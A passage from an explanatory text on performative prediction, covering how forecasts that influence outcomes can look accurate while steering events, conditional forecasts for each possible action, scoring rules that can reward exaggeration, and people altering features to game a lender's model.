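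Those forecasts are also the least accurate available in this example, with an average squared error of about 0.25. Announcing 0% would make the event happen 1% of the time, and announcing 100% would make it happen 99% of the time. Either forecast would have an average squared error of 0.01. A forecaster can therefore become more accurate by pushing events towards certainty. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, to distinguish it from learning how things already are.

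When a prediction affects the outcome, its accuracy doesn't show whether a different prediction would have led to a better outcome. Announcing a 0% chance that borrowers will default and announcing a 100% chance would be equally accurate, but the first would leave almost all of them solvent and the second would ruin almost all of them. Similarly, if doctors give only comfort care to patients who a model predicts will die, most of those patients will die, including some whom treatment would have saved, and the model will appear highly accurate.

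### Forecasts for each possible action

A forecaster can avoid much of this by giving a separate forecast for each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified Covid-19 example. A government orders social distancing if the forecast chance of many cases is above one half. An outbreak always happens without distancing and never happens with it. Any single forecast is therefore wrong, but the pair of forecasts "many cases without distancing, few with it" is right whatever the government does. Climate scientists do something similar when they project temperatures for several air pollution scenarios.

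In the lender's case, this means forecasting arrears at each interest rate. Fixing the rate stops the forecast from affecting arrears through the rate, much as holding glucagon steady isolated the direct effect of glucose on insulin. This works only if the forecast has no other route to the outcome and no hidden cause affects both the action and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that, for an investigator who knows only the causal graph, these conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a correct forecast exists. If a frightening Covid forecast also led people to stay at home before the government acted, the forecast for "no distancing" would itself change the number of cases.

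Records cannot confirm or refute a forecast for an action that was not taken. If the government always orders distancing, nobody sees what would have happened without it, and a forecaster could exaggerate the forecast for no distancing without being caught. Someone still has to learn the effect of each action through an experiment or a substitute for one.

Scoring a forecaster only on the forecast for the action taken can reward dishonesty. Suppose an outbreak is certain without distancing and has a 50% chance with it, and the government picks whichever action has the lower forecast. If the forecaster reports these probabilities honestly, the government orders distancing and the average squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster instead announces 100% with distancing and 99% without, the government does nothing, the outbreak occurs, and the squared error is 0.0001.

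Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot in general prevent this, even when the conditional forecasts are well defined. One of their remedies is to tie the forecaster's reward to the result the decision-maker wants, here fewer outbreaks, so that the honest forecaster does better. Adding a suitably scaled ordinary score also gives the forecaster a reason to report the right probability for the action taken. Their other remedy is to score an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the outcomes it produces.

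None of this helps if people change the features as well as the outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that customers may alter their payment habits to look safer to a lender's model, and that a family may buy books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a child's success at school. The old link between features and outcomes then breaks down. Forecasting arrears separately for each interest rate does not solve this problem, because customers have already changed their records by the time the lender sets a rate.
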